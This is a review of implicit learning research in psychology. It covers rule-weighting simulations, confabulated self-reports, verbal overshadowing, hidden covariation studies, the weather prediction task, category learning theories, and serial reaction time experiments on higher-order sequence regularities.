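Druhan and Mathews built a computer simulation to find out what the partners were missing. They picked two learners at random and translated everything they had told their partners into rules of the form "if a string begins with SCT, choose it". One learner had stated 104 different rules and the other 144. Perruchet and colleagues note that most of the instructions in Mathews's study were about particular pairs or triples of letters in particular places, as the fragment theory predicts.

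With that many rules, conflicts are common. Suppose one of the five strings begins with SCT and another ends in VV, and the learner has recommended both features. The partner has to decide which matters more. The simulation, called THIYOS (short for "the ideal yoked subject"), resolved such conflicts with a kind of auction. Every rule that matched one of the strings was a candidate, and the strongest candidates went through to a final round, in which each made a bid:

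bid = *b* × (*s* × strength + *r* × specificity + *v* × support)

Strength is how well the rule has worked in the past, specificity is how much detail it gives about the string, and support is the number of other rules that favour the same choice. The remaining letters are constants that set the weights. The program chose the string with the winning bid.

The researchers first ran the program without feedback on its choices, and it did about as well as the human partners. When they added feedback, each rule in the final round lost part of its strength, and rules that had supported a correct choice received a reward. Good rules grew stronger and bad ones weaker, but the program could not create new ones. Its scores improved, and after three passes through the whole experiment they were close to those of the original learners.

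Druhan and Mathews concluded that the learners could state their rules but not how much to trust each one. On this view, much of tacit knowledge consists of the weights people give to their rules. This is plausible for other skills too. For example, a doctor may be able to list every sign of a disease but not say how much a slight fever should count against a normal blood test.

The result rests on two learners, and the program had advantages that the partners lacked. It kept every rule from every earlier block and went through the same 600 trials three times with the answers. That much feedback might make a fairly poor set of rules look adequate. As with Perruchet and Pacteau's simulation of letter-pair knowledge, the match shows only that the stated rules, with the right weights, could produce the learners' performance. The two learners' rules were also very different, and Mathews's learners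 showed no sign of converging on common rules even after hundreds of examples, so the instructions a partner received depended a good deal on the teacher.

### Explanations that people make up

All these methods assume that when people explain what they do, they are at least trying to report something they know. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that this is often untrue. They reviewed experiments on judgement and choice and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses, and that when asked for a reason, people report a cause that seems plausible, much as an outside observer would.

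In one of their examples, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports can be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, which fits the difference between the two versions of the computer person. In the sugar factory, the obvious theory is that more workers make more sugar. A manager who writes this down may only be repeating common sense about factories, so the statement is weak evidence of how that manager has been choosing.

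Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. One reanalysis found that people did have access to the causes of their judgements. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed that people who think aloud report the information they are attending to at that moment, which is held in short-term memory. Such reports are useful evidence, whereas explanations put together afterwards may draw on much else. By that standard, written answers at the end of a factory session are a poor source and a running commentary is a better one, though it would still leave out anything that influenced a choice without the person attending to it.

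This problem affects the teach-aloud method less than a questionnaire, because the method scores instructions by whether they help a partner. An invented rule, however plausible, helps only if it happens to be correct. But the method cannot reveal knowledge that the learner has replaced with a neater explanation.

### When describing does harm

Asking for a description might also damage the knowledge. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who watched a video of a bank robbery and then described the robber were worse at picking him out of a line-up than people who instead listed American states and their capitals. The difference was 25 percentage points in one of their studies and 22 in another. The effect, which they called verbal overshadowing, became a textbook finding, but later studies often found a smaller effect, and Schooler (2014) described it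 as sometimes difficult to replicate.

To measure the size of the effect, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories with the original video and line-up. Participants watched the 44-second robbery and spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals. They then tried to pick him out from eight faces, with the option of saying he was not there. The session also included a 20-minute crossword, and the results depended heavily on when it came.

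In 31 laboratories, participants wrote the description straight after the video and did the crossword before the line-up. Those who had described the robber identified him 4.0 percentage points less often than those who had not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). The coordinators had meant to put the crossword before the description, as in the better-known 1990 study, but had reversed the order by mistake. When 22 of the laboratories ran the intended version, with the description just before the line-up, the difference was 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and those who had described the robber did worse in every laboratory.

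The effect is therefore real, and it is substantial when the description comes just before the line-up. No single laboratory would have detected the smaller effect, since none of the 31 results could rule out a difference of zero on its own. Moving the crossword changed both the wait before the description and the wait after it, so the experiments do not show which of them matters.

It is also unclear whether describing the robber harmed people's memory of him. Among participants who failed to pick him, those who had described him were more likely than those who had listed countries to say he was absent rather than choose an innocent face. Writing a description may have made people more reluctant to choose anyone. Every line-up included the robber, so caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without him to separate caution from poorer memory.

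The participants saw the robber only once and briefly, so describing may not do similar harm to knowledge built up over many trials. Talking aloud did no harm in Berry and Broadbent's experiments.

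## Hidden covariations and many-cue forecasting, 1986–2019

People who run the sugar factory know there is a system to master, but in the 1980s Pawel Lewicki, a psychologist at the University of Tulsa, studied covariations that people had no reason to look for, such as one between strangers' hair and their personalities. He drew bolder conclusions than Reber. In *Nonconscious Acquisition of Information* (1992), Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska argued that unconscious learning is faster than conscious thought and can handle relations too complex for conscious thought to use.

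Barker and Andrade (2007), in *Hidden co-variation detection produces faster, not slower, social judgements*, describe Lewicki's 1986 experiment on hair length and character. Participants looked at photographs of faces and heard about each person's character. Hair length was paired with one of two traits, kindness or capability, so the short-haired people might all be kind and the long-haired ones all capable. When participants then judged new faces, those who had seen kind people with short hair took longer to decide whether a new short-haired person was kind. They did not mention hair when the experimenter asked how they had made their judgments.

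Slower answers are an odd sign of learning. Lewicki explained them with a model in which people answer a question at once if they have nothing relevant in memory, but need time to search any relevant information they do have. Barker and Andrade object that the model was meant for facts people deliberately retrieve from memory, and that Lewicki's participants knew no facts about the new faces.

Lewicki also thought that such learning could go wrong unnoticed. In several experiments, people first saw material with a hidden covariation and then judged a long series of new cases that gave it no support. Yet their judgements followed the covariation more and more closely as the series went on. Lewicki and colleagues suggested that a slight bias makes ambiguous cases look like confirmation, which strengthens the bias. Throughout, people still said they believed that the feature and the trait were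 unrelated.

### The professors and the four quadrants

In 1988 Lewicki, Hill and Bizot tested members of a university psychology department, who knew that the study was about nonconscious cognition and tried hard to work it out. An X appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and the participants pressed the matching key as fast as they could. They did this 3,600 times in the main part of the session.

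The trials came in groups of five, but nobody told the professors this. The first two positions in each group were nearly random, except that the X never appeared in the same place twice in a row. Each of the other three depended on the two positions before it. For instance, if the X moved horizontally from the first position to the second, it moved vertically to the third. The fourth and fifth positions followed different rules.

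The professors became faster on the last three positions than on the first two, and the gap widened with practice. When the experimenters rearranged the rules among the last three positions for another 480 trials, performance dropped sharply on those positions but hardly changed on the first two. The professors noticed the drop, but some blamed threatening subliminal images. None came close to describing the rules. In a related experiment published in 1987, students were offered $100 and unlimited time to find a hidden pattern they had apparently learned. Some spent many hours on it without success.

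Perruchet, Gallego and Savy (1990), in *A Critical Reappraisal of the Evidence for Unconscious Abstraction of Deterministic Rules*, found a much simpler regularity in the 1988 material. From any quarter of the screen the X can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally, so in a random sequence each kind of move should make up a third of the total. Lewicki's rules reduced horizontal moves to 20 per cent. They also made the X return to the place it had just left on only 11 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent by chance. People respond slowly to rare events, and these rare moves were concentrated at the start of each group. Returns occurred only in the first two positions, and horizontal moves made up 34 per cent of the moves there but 11 per cent in the last three. Rearranging the rules raised the share of horizontal moves in the last three positions from 11 to 33 per cent, which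 would slow people down even if they had never learned a rule.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the third position. The X could move horizontally to the third position but never to the fourth or fifth. If response times depend on rarity, people should respond more slowly to the third position than to the last two. Perruchet and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 students. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the main part of the session.

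| Move | First and second positions | Third position | Fourth and fifth positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, returning | 546 | never occurs | never occurs |
| Vertical or diagonal, returning | 511 | never occurs | never occurs |
| Horizontal, not returning | 486 | 479 | never occurs |
| Vertical or diagonal, not returning | 428 | 433 | 423 |

Response times depended on the kind of move and hardly at all on its position in the group. Among moves of the same kind, people were no slower in the supposedly unpredictable positions than in the rule-governed ones. When the rules later changed, people slowed down in the fourth and fifth positions but not in the third, where horizontal moves were as common as before.

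Half the students also had to guess where the X would go on occasional trials when a question mark replaced it. They seldom guessed a return or a horizontal move, but they avoided returns about equally throughout the group of five, so they had apparently not learned that the groups existed. They did know more than which moves were rare. On some trials in the third and fourth positions, avoiding rare moves still left two possible places, and students chose the right one more often than they would have by that strategy alone. In the third position, for example, they were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 45 per cent or so expected from avoiding rare moves.

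Perruchet and colleagues traced the surplus to a third-order regularity. Over four successive trials, the X appeared in all four quarters 48 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent in a random sequence without repeats. Anyone who expected the X in the quarter where it had not recently appeared would guess correctly on the trials in question. Perruchet and colleagues conceded that the guesses also fit Lewicki's suggestion that people learned some of the rules or memorised some of the sequences.

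A professor who remarked that the X rarely went straight back would have identified much of what was speeding up the responses, but the interviewers would probably have dismissed the remark as irrelevant. The failure to report the rules is therefore not evidence that people knew them unconsciously. The learning that occurred may still have been unconscious, because making the same movement many times could speed it up whether or not the person knows how common it is.

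### Attempts to repeat the effect

The reanalysis did not cover Lewicki's experiments with faces, but other laboratories had trouble reproducing those. Hilde Hendrickx and four colleagues reported in 1997 that only one of their replications produced the expected result. In a review of this work, *Implicit Covariation Learning*, Hendrickx and De Houwer (1997) concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust, although they thought other procedures produced implicit learning of covariations more easily.

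Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska replied that the effect appears only when people take in the material as a whole, as they do with real and meaningful things, rather than analysing it. Barker and Andrade point out that some of the positive results came from searches through grids of characters and from pictures of brain scans, which are not much like everyday social life. In 2001, however, Stamov-Roßnagel found some support for the reply. People picked up a covariation in brain scans when they looked at each scan as a whole, but not when they were told to attend to its quarters separately. The scans also had to be shown briefly, because longer viewing let people notice the covariation consciously.

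This makes Lewicki's condition testable, whereas before it served only to explain failures. Two other studies still found little or no evidence of learning without awareness. Hoffmann and Sebald had people search for playing cards in 2005, and with one exception only those who became aware of the covariation learned it. Barker and Andrade suggest that searching for a particular card might encourage analysis. *Utilization of covariation knowledge in source monitoring* (2007) describes three experiments in which an inconspicuous feature of the items covaried with their source. When people later had to remember each item's source, only those who could state the covariation afterwards showed a bias towards it.

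Barker and Andrade's own attempt to repeat the 1986 study had a better result, but it did not reproduce Lewicki's. Lewicki had used different faces for long and short hair, so a difference between faces could have been mistaken for an effect of hair length. Barker and Andrade edited their photographs so that every face could appear with either length. Thirty-two students saw six faces for 15 seconds each while hearing descriptions such as "she does a great deal for others". They then saw each of four new faces twice, once with the question "Kind?" and once with "Capable?".

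The students answered faster when the question matched what they had seen, taking 2.70 seconds on average compared with 2.92. They said yes to about 83 per cent of matching questions and 67 per cent of the others. When asked afterwards whether they had relied on something in the person's appearance, all said they had, typically naming the eyes or the smile.

The yes answers are better evidence than the response times, because learning could change them in only one direction. Lewicki counted slower responses as a sign of learning, while Barker and Andrade counted faster ones, and a difference is more likely to appear by chance when either direction counts. The difference in response times was also only just significant. The check on awareness was one open question that did not mention hair, so a student who had noticed the hair but thought the smile mattered more could have given the same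 answer as one who had not noticed it.

### Forecasting from unreliable cues

The hidden rules in Lewicki's experiments had no exceptions. Most cues outside the laboratory do, and a task from 1994 builds the exceptions in. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, asked people to predict one of two outcomes from four cues. In the best-known version, the weather prediction task, the cues are tarot cards and the outcomes are rain and sunshine. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for*, give the usual probabilities:

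| Card | Rain | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 25% |
| Second | 57% | 43% |
| Third | 43% | 57% |
| Fourth | 25% | 75% |

Each trial shows one, two or three cards, in one of 14 combinations. The person forecasts rain or sunshine and then learns the actual weather. The same cards are sometimes followed by rain and sometimes by sunshine, so remembering a particular trial helps little and may mislead. People do better by learning over many trials which weather usually follows which cards.

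Knowlton and colleagues therefore expected the task to depend on a kind of learning that amnesia spares. Amnesic patients improved from 50 per cent correct to about 65 per cent at the same rate as healthy people, who overtook them only with further training. In later work, patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs a deep brain structure called the striatum, showed the opposite pattern and learned poorly early in training. Many researchers concluded that the striatum learns such associations without the conscious memory that amnesia damages. However, some amnesic patients whose brains had been short of oxygen did worse than healthy people from the start and never caught up.

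The inference from patients to everyone else also assumed that healthy people learn to combine all the cards, but they need not. Bochud-Fragnière and her colleagues replaced the cards with sea animals and raised the strongest probabilities to 80 per cent. In their design, a person who watched only one of the two most reliable animals, forecasting sun when it appeared and snow when it did not, would be right on 80 of the 100 trials. Someone who knew every combination perfectly would be right on only 84. A good score therefore gives almost no indication of what a person has learned, and a rule about one animal is easy to put into words.

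In 2002, Gluck and colleagues asked people how they did the task and compared their choices on each trial with several possible strategies. Most people's choices best fitted the strategy of learning only what each card meant when it appeared alone. Their descriptions of what they were doing did not always match the strategy that fitted their choices. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues questioned this way of identifying strategies, because several strategies usually fit the same person's choices about equally well.

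They looked instead at how 20 successful learners handled each combination. People did better than chance on almost all of them, and used the weaker cues when the stronger ones were absent. The exceptions were the two combinations in which the strong cues pointed in opposite directions and a weak cue had to decide between them. On these, people were right only 54 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that people combine all the cues. But one of these combinations came up only three times and the other five, with outcomes split two to one and three to two, so even someone who weighed every cue perfectly would have had little evidence to learn from.

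### Whether forecasters know what they rely on

Amnesic patients' success suggested that learners need not be conscious of what they have learned. In 2003, Evans and colleagues directly tested whether healthy people are. Participants learned to judge job candidates from several test scores, only some of which mattered. They used the relevant scores better than their ratings of each score's importance would suggest, and the researchers concluded that they had learned largely implicitly.

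Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), found the conclusion premature. Participants rated the scores only after 40 further trials without feedback, and each session contained three tasks whose scores were all labelled A to F. Someone who knew that score C mattered in the second task could easily have confused it with score C in the third.

In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006) removed the delay by asking people who were learning to forecast from four cues to rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each one. They estimated actual reliance with rolling regression, a statistical method that calculates how strongly each cue influenced a person's choices within a moving window of successive trials. The ratings and the estimates agreed closely, and both showed that people distinguished strong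 cues from weak ones early in training. A further experiment showed that making the ratings did not change how accurately people forecast.

This is strong evidence against the view that people learn the weather task without knowing what they are doing. It does not settle whether conscious knowledge guides the forecasts, because people could notice which cues were influencing them without that knowledge causing their choices. It also undermines the argument from amnesia. Speekenbrink, Channon and Shanks, in *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008), found that amnesic patients learned in the same way as healthy people and had good explicit knowledge of the task. If that is right, their success does not require a separate implicit system, and they could fall behind later because they learn more slowly. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning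 Systems* contains evidence on the other side. Doing a second task at the same time made people worse at telling strong cards from weak ones when they had studied cards paired with outcomes, but not when they had learned from feedback. So learning from feedback seems to need less attention, though people who learned this way could still say which cards were strong.

Professionals who judge from many cues have often seemed to have less insight into their own judgments. In 1972 Slovic and colleagues compared the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they gave to eight pieces of information with the weights their stock choices implied, and found a correlation of only 0.34. People making such judgments tend to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate that of major ones. Druhan and Mathews found a similar gap in learners of artificial grammars, who could state their rules but not how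 much to trust each one.

People seem to find it easier to recognise the weight they give each cue than to state it. Harries and colleagues had 32 doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, the doctors looked at bar charts of the weights behind the decisions of twelve doctors, including themselves, and chose the three that seemed most like their own. They included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

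Even so, in earlier studies of this kind by Reilly and Doherty, the weights people stated almost always predicted their new judgements less well than weights calculated from their past judgements. Newell and Shanks reply that people state their weights once, after hundreds of decisions, while the calculation uses all those decisions, so the stated weights should be noisier. Asking more carefully can help. When Ikomi and Guion held structured interviews with 19 flight instructors, the accounts of 12 predicted their judgements better than the calculated weights did.

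Newell and Shanks conclude from this and other research that unconscious influences on decisions, if they exist, are narrow. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has established an intelligent unconscious of the kind Lewicki described, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

### Categories without a simple verbal rule

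The weather task was a poor test for a separate implicit system because one simple rule works so well on it. Researchers therefore designed categories for which simple rules are much less successful. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, used rectangles filled with green dots. The rectangles varied in size and dot density, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In one task, small rectangles belonged to category A and large ones to category B, a rule anyone can state. In the other, called information integration, a typical A had size 40 and density 60, and a typical B had size 60 and density 40.

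The second rule is easy to state in numbers: choose A if the density is higher than the size. But participants see only rectangles, and they cannot see whether a rectangle is denser than it is large. A learner might say that A's are "dense for their size", but that does not specify how dense a rectangle of a given size has to be. Sorting by one dimension alone works fairly well. In the nearly identical categories of *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning*, the best such rule is 78.5 per cent accurate.

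The leading two-system theory is COVIS, short for competition between verbal and implicit systems. Its explicit system makes up rules, holds them in working memory and tests them. Its implicit system directly links what the person sees to a response. When the person learns that a response was right, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the link only if traces of the stimulus and the response are still active. Late feedback should therefore impair learning in the implicit system but not in the explicit one, since a person can keep a rule in mind until the feedback comes.

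In 2014 Smith and colleagues tested this by withholding feedback until the end of every six trials. People did worse at the task that needed both dimensions but not at the one that needed only size, as the theory predicts. The researchers considered this difference some of the strongest evidence for two systems. When Edmunds and colleagues repeated the experiment with 87 students, delay cut accuracy in the last 100 trials from 82 to 71 per cent in the two-dimension task, and from 85 to 84 per cent in the size task. Eight of the 11 people they excluded for failing to learn had been in the two-dimension group with late feedback, so the delay probably did more harm than these figures show. People can score not far below 82 per cent using a single dimension, so some of those with immediate feedback may never have combined the two.

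The comparison has a weakness, because the two tasks differ both in whether a rule can be put into words and in how many things a person must attend to. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky addressed this in 2019 by adding a third task, whose rule is easy to state but uses two dimensions, such as "A if the line is both long and steep". COVIS assigns this task to the explicit system, so late feedback should not impair learning, but it impaired learning as much as in the information-integration task. They concluded that late feedback impairs learning of any category that places heavy demands on memory, whether or not people can describe it, and that one system is enough to explain the results.

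They had used plain lines, whereas Smith used rectangles of dots. Edmunds and colleagues reproduced both sets of results using each study's original materials. But with the dot patterns, delayed feedback harmed learning of the two-dimensional rule less than it harmed the information-integration task. A purely memory-based account does not predict that difference, and COVIS does not predict that it would disappear when lines replace dots. It is hard to say what the 2014 finding shows until someone can explain why the type of picture matters.

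COVIS also badly fails two of three benchmark tests, according to *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, mainly because it predicts that people will do better than they do. The model assumes that people routinely switch between its two systems from one trial to the next, but people find it extremely difficult to alternate between a stated rule and a practised response. These problems are stronger evidence against how the model combines its two systems than against the existence of two systems.

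The same holds for a test with sounds instead of pictures. *Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration* describes two experiments in which people had to categorize sounds by combining two features, without a rule they could state. If a separate implicit system handles this kind of learning, people with good procedural memory, the kind used for skills, should learn fastest. In the first experiment, only declarative memory, the kind used for facts and events, made a difference to how long people managed to combine the features. In the second, which gave people an extra day and drew their attention to the boundary between the categories, procedural memory and working memory both mattered.

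## Sequences and the order of the regularities people learn, 1987–2010

The rules in Lewicki's four-quadrant experiment happened to make some moves rare, and the rare moves slowed people down. Later researchers tried to design sequences without such clues so that they could tell how many earlier events people were combining. Most used the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987.

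### The serial reaction time task

*Generalized lessons about sequence learning* (Schwarb and Schumacher, 2012) describes the original experiments. An asterisk appeared at one of four places on a screen, and the participant pressed the matching button. The asterisk then vanished, and half a second later another appeared. For one group the places were random, except that the asterisk never appeared in the same place twice in a row. For the other group they followed the sequence 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1, repeated ten times in each block. Over eight blocks, the sequence group became faster and more accurate than the random group.

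Eleven of the 12 said afterwards that they had noticed a sequence. Nissen and Bullemer's evidence for learning without awareness came from people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who learned the sequence without noticing that there was one. In their 1998 review, Cleeremans and colleagues report that amnesic patients do almost as well as healthy people on sequence tasks, although they are poor at predicting the next position when asked. The reviewers still thought it too early to infer a separate memory system, because others had criticised the methods of these studies. Another reason for caution is that the same inference from amnesia was later questioned in research on the weather prediction task.

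When people in another of Nissen and Bullemer's experiments also had to count low-pitched tones while they pressed the buttons, those with the sequence did no better than those without it. Cohen, Ivry and Keele found in 1990 that the effect of counting tones depends on the sequence. People who were counting could still learn 1-4-3-5-2, in which every position has only one successor, and 1-2-3-2-4-3, in which positions 1 and 4 have only one successor. They could not learn 2-1-3-2-3-1, in which every position has two possible successors, although people without the extra task learned it.

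Researchers now usually compare each person's speed on a practised sequence with their speed on a new one. People practise one sequence for several blocks, switch to a different one for a single block, and then return to the original. Those who have learned the original slow down when it disappears and speed up when it comes back. This comparison works well for groups but poorly for individuals. Oliveira, Hayiou-Thomas and Henderson (2024), in *Reliability of the serial reaction time task*, had adults do the task in two sessions and found correlations below 0.31 between their two scores, however similar the two sequences were. A person's score is therefore a poor measure of how well they learn sequences.

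### When the last position is not enough

Slowing down shows that people had learned something about the old sequence, but not how many earlier positions they were using. Nissen and Bullemer's sequence contains clues of several orders. Position 3 leads to position 2 two times out of three, which is a first-order clue. The last two positions usually determine the next one. But after 3-2, the asterisk goes to 4 if it was at 1 before the 3, and to 1 if it was at 4, so predicting it with certainty requires the last three positions.

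In 1994 Reed and Johnson used sequences in which the last two positions together determine the next one, but the last position alone does not predict it. *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* (2021) gives an example that later researchers used, the 12-step sequence 3-4-2-3-1-2-1-4-3-2-4-1. Each position occurs three times and is followed once by each of the other three. The table shows where the light goes next.

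| Light is now at | Came from 1 | Came from 2 | Came from 3 | Came from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | – | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

A person who knows only that the light is at 1 can do no better than guess among the other three positions, but one who also remembers that it came from 2 can be sure it will go to 4.

This sequence is usually paired with 3-4-1-2-4-3-1-4-2-1-3-2. Like the first sequence, the second uses every position and every move equally often and returns to the place it has just left only once per cycle. But it differs from the first in all 12 cells of the table. If people trained on one sequence slow down when the other replaces it, the rarity of particular moves cannot be the reason. Reed and Johnson found that people learned sequences of this kind, and argued that people are much less likely to become aware of them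 than of simpler ones.

Higher orders are harder to learn partly because there are more contexts to tell apart. A context is the run of earlier positions a person must remember to predict the next one. With six positions and no immediate repeats, the number of contexts of order *n* is 6 × 5^(*n*−1). Experimenters can slow this growth by letting each position lead to only two others, which reduces the number to 6 × 2^(*n*−1). The last column shows how often each context would come up, on average, in 4,500 key presses, or about three sessions of practice.

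| Order | Contexts with five possible successors | Contexts with two possible successors | Average occurrences with two successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 750 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 375 |
| 3 | 150 | 24 | 188 |
| 4 | 750 | 48 | 94 |
| 5 | 3,750 | 96 | 47 |
| 6 | 18,750 | 192 | 23 |

If one of the two successors follows a sixth-order context 60 per cent of the time, and the context occurs 23 times, that successor will appear about 14 times and the other about nine. Even someone keeping a written tally would have trouble telling this from a 50–50 split.

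### Sixty thousand key presses

Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences*, gave people far more practice. Six staff and students at Carnegie Mellon University each completed 20 sessions, with 60,000 recorded key presses in all. The participants believed the study was about practice and motor performance. A dot appeared below one of six positions, and a small grammar like Reber's, running in a loop, chose where it went. On 15 per cent of trials, the program replaced the grammar's choice with a random position. This made the sequence impossible to memorise, and it meant every position sometimes appeared where the grammar did not allow it, so the researchers could compare people's speed on expected and unexpected positions.

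The difference in speed grew with practice. In the first two sessions, the previous position alone best explained which responses were fast, but over the whole experiment the previous two positions explained them better. To test whether people were also sensitive to the position three steps back, the researchers compared runs that differed only there. With letters standing for positions, the grammar allowed S but not T after X-T-V, and T but not S after P-T-V. In such comparisons, people responded faster to the position the grammar allowed, by 11 milliseconds during the first eight sessions and 23 milliseconds during the last eight. The researchers found no sign that the position four steps back made a difference, even in the final sessions.

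In interviews afterwards, all six people said that the dot often alternated between two positions, and five could name two pairs of positions where this happened. These patterns corresponded to two small loops in the grammar. The rest of the sequence seemed random to them. They had sometimes tried to use the patterns to anticipate the dot, but felt that this made them slower and less accurate. They therefore had some explicit knowledge, though much less than their response times reflected.

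### Separating the orders

A fast response to S after X-T-V does not show that the person combined all three positions, because X alone may make S likely three steps later, whatever comes in between. Remillard and Clark (2001), in *Implicit Learning of First-, Second-, and Third-Order Transition Probabilities*, pointed out this problem and several others, and built sequences to avoid them. Each position could lead to only two others. In the second-order sequences, those two were equally likely given the current position alone, but given the previous position as well, one had a 60 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent.

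The researchers also had to control for which fingers people used. In the six-position experiment, a move between two fingers of the same hand was about 75 milliseconds faster than a move between hands, even in the third session, a difference much larger than any effect of learning. They matched each pair of 60 and 40 per cent moves with a pair of 50 per cent moves that made similar demands on the hands, and rotated the probabilities among the moves across people. The speed gain in the table is how much faster people were on the likelier move than on the less likely one, minus the same difference for the matched pair. The figure for third-order moves doesn't subtract the matched pair's difference, and is estimated from the published test statistics for the second and third sessions. The other figures come from the third session.

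| Experiment | People | Key presses each | Order | Speed gain | Awareness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | about 3,750 | First | 43 ms | 44% of answers favoured the likelier move, 35% the other |
| 2 | 20 | about 4,700 | Second | 13 ms | Average estimates of 51% and 49% for the 60% and 40% moves |
| 3 | 24 | about 4,500 | First | 35 ms | 54% correct |
| 3 | 24 | about 4,500 | Second | 14 ms | 47% correct |
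| 3 | 24 | about 4,500 | Third | about 5 ms | 50% correct |
| 4 | 6 | about 27,000 | First | 39 ms | 83% correct |
| 4 | 6 | about 27,000 | Second | 17 ms | 71% correct |

People learned regularities of all three orders, but the gain fell by more than half with each additional position. Most of the gain appeared within the first two sessions. People also responded steadily faster as a move became more likely, by about 20 milliseconds for every ten percentage points if the regularity was first-order and about 7 milliseconds if it was second-order. These rates roughly predicted the differences other laboratories had found with much more uneven probabilities.

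In the awareness test of the third experiment, people watched the target move through one, two or three positions, then chose which of two marked positions was more likely to come next. They could have as many replays as they wanted. Each person answered only two questions about first-order moves, so the test could easily have missed a little knowledge.

After 15 sessions, the six people in the fourth experiment together answered 10 of the 12 first-order questions correctly, which was better than chance. They also got 17 of the 24 second-order questions right, but with so few people that could have been luck. This explicit knowledge did not seem to help them respond faster. Their speed gains were about as large as those in the third experiment and did not grow reliably between the second and fifteenth sessions.

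Remillard and Clark concluded that the knowledge starts out implicit and becomes explicit with long practice. Perruchet, Bigand and Benoit-Gonin (1997), in *The emergence of explicit knowledge during the early phase of learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments with a repeating sequence, people could recognise pieces of it, or judge which moves were likely, after only two blocks of training. Reliable explicit knowledge appeared even when the conditions prevented people from speeding up on the sequence, so it could hardly have developed from the skill. The findings may differ because people can recall a short repeating sequence, whereas a 60–40 tendency produces no fixed series to recall.

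The third-order sequences in the 2001 study had a flaw, in that the position two steps back did not affect which position came next. For example, the next position was 2 on 60 per cent of trials after both 2-1-3 and 2-6-3. Remillard and Clark noted that they had introduced this flaw by accident and could have avoided it. Their participants could therefore have gained their 5 milliseconds by combining only the last position and the one three steps back.

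### Fourth order and beyond

Remillard (2008), in *Implicit learning of second-, third-, and fourth-order adjacent and nonadjacent sequential dependencies*, acknowledged that flaws of this kind had prevented any conclusions about the third and fourth orders. Using new sequences without these flaws, he found that people could learn second-, third- and fourth-order regularities, some of which depended on consecutive positions and others on positions separated by irrelevant ones. In 2010 he extended the finding to fifth- and sixth-order probabilities. If each position again has two possible successors, a sixth-order sequence has 192 contexts, as shown in the last row of the earlier table.

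Several experiments suggest that practised finger movements are unlikely to fully explain a speed gain of this kind. After people had learned a sequence with four fingers, Cohen and colleagues had them continue with one index finger, and they kept all the benefit. In a study by Howard and colleagues, people who had only watched the targets showed as much learning when they began to respond as people who had responded from the start, although the psychologist Daniel Willingham suspected that many of the watchers had learned the sequence explicitly. Remillard (2011), in *Pure perceptual-based learning of second-, third-, and fourth-order sequential probabilities*, separated the target's location from the required response, and people still learned regularities of all three orders. The learning could still depend on eye movements, because people tend to prepare an eye movement to any place they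 attend to.

The second-order result also holds with little practice and many more people. Trach, Carcamo and colleagues (2025), in *Human Learning of Non-Markov Structures*, recruited 100 people online for a session of about 15 minutes. Each of five keys had two neighbours on an invisible ring, and the sequence moved from one neighbour to the next. Each key was followed equally often by its two neighbours, but the sequence continued in the same direction around the ring 75 per cent of the time. People became faster and more accurate when it continued than when it turned back. A second group of 100 people, whose sequences turned back half the time, responded faster on the turns, probably because a turn repeats a key pressed a moment earlier. The first group also showed this tendency at the start of the session and had to overcome it as they learned the regularity.

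### Do people learn more than they could reason about?

A sixth-order regularity seems too complex for anyone to work out deliberately. In 2005, Halford and colleagues measured the limits of deliberate reasoning by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a drug might help women more than men (a two-way interaction), and that gap might be wider among older patients (a three-way interaction). Understanding an interaction requires considering all its variables together. People were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can consider at most about four variables together.

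A regularity that depends on six earlier positions is an interaction among six variables if the experimenter removes every lower-order clue. Together, the two results suggest that people can learn, without trying, regularities with two more variables than they can deliberately understand.

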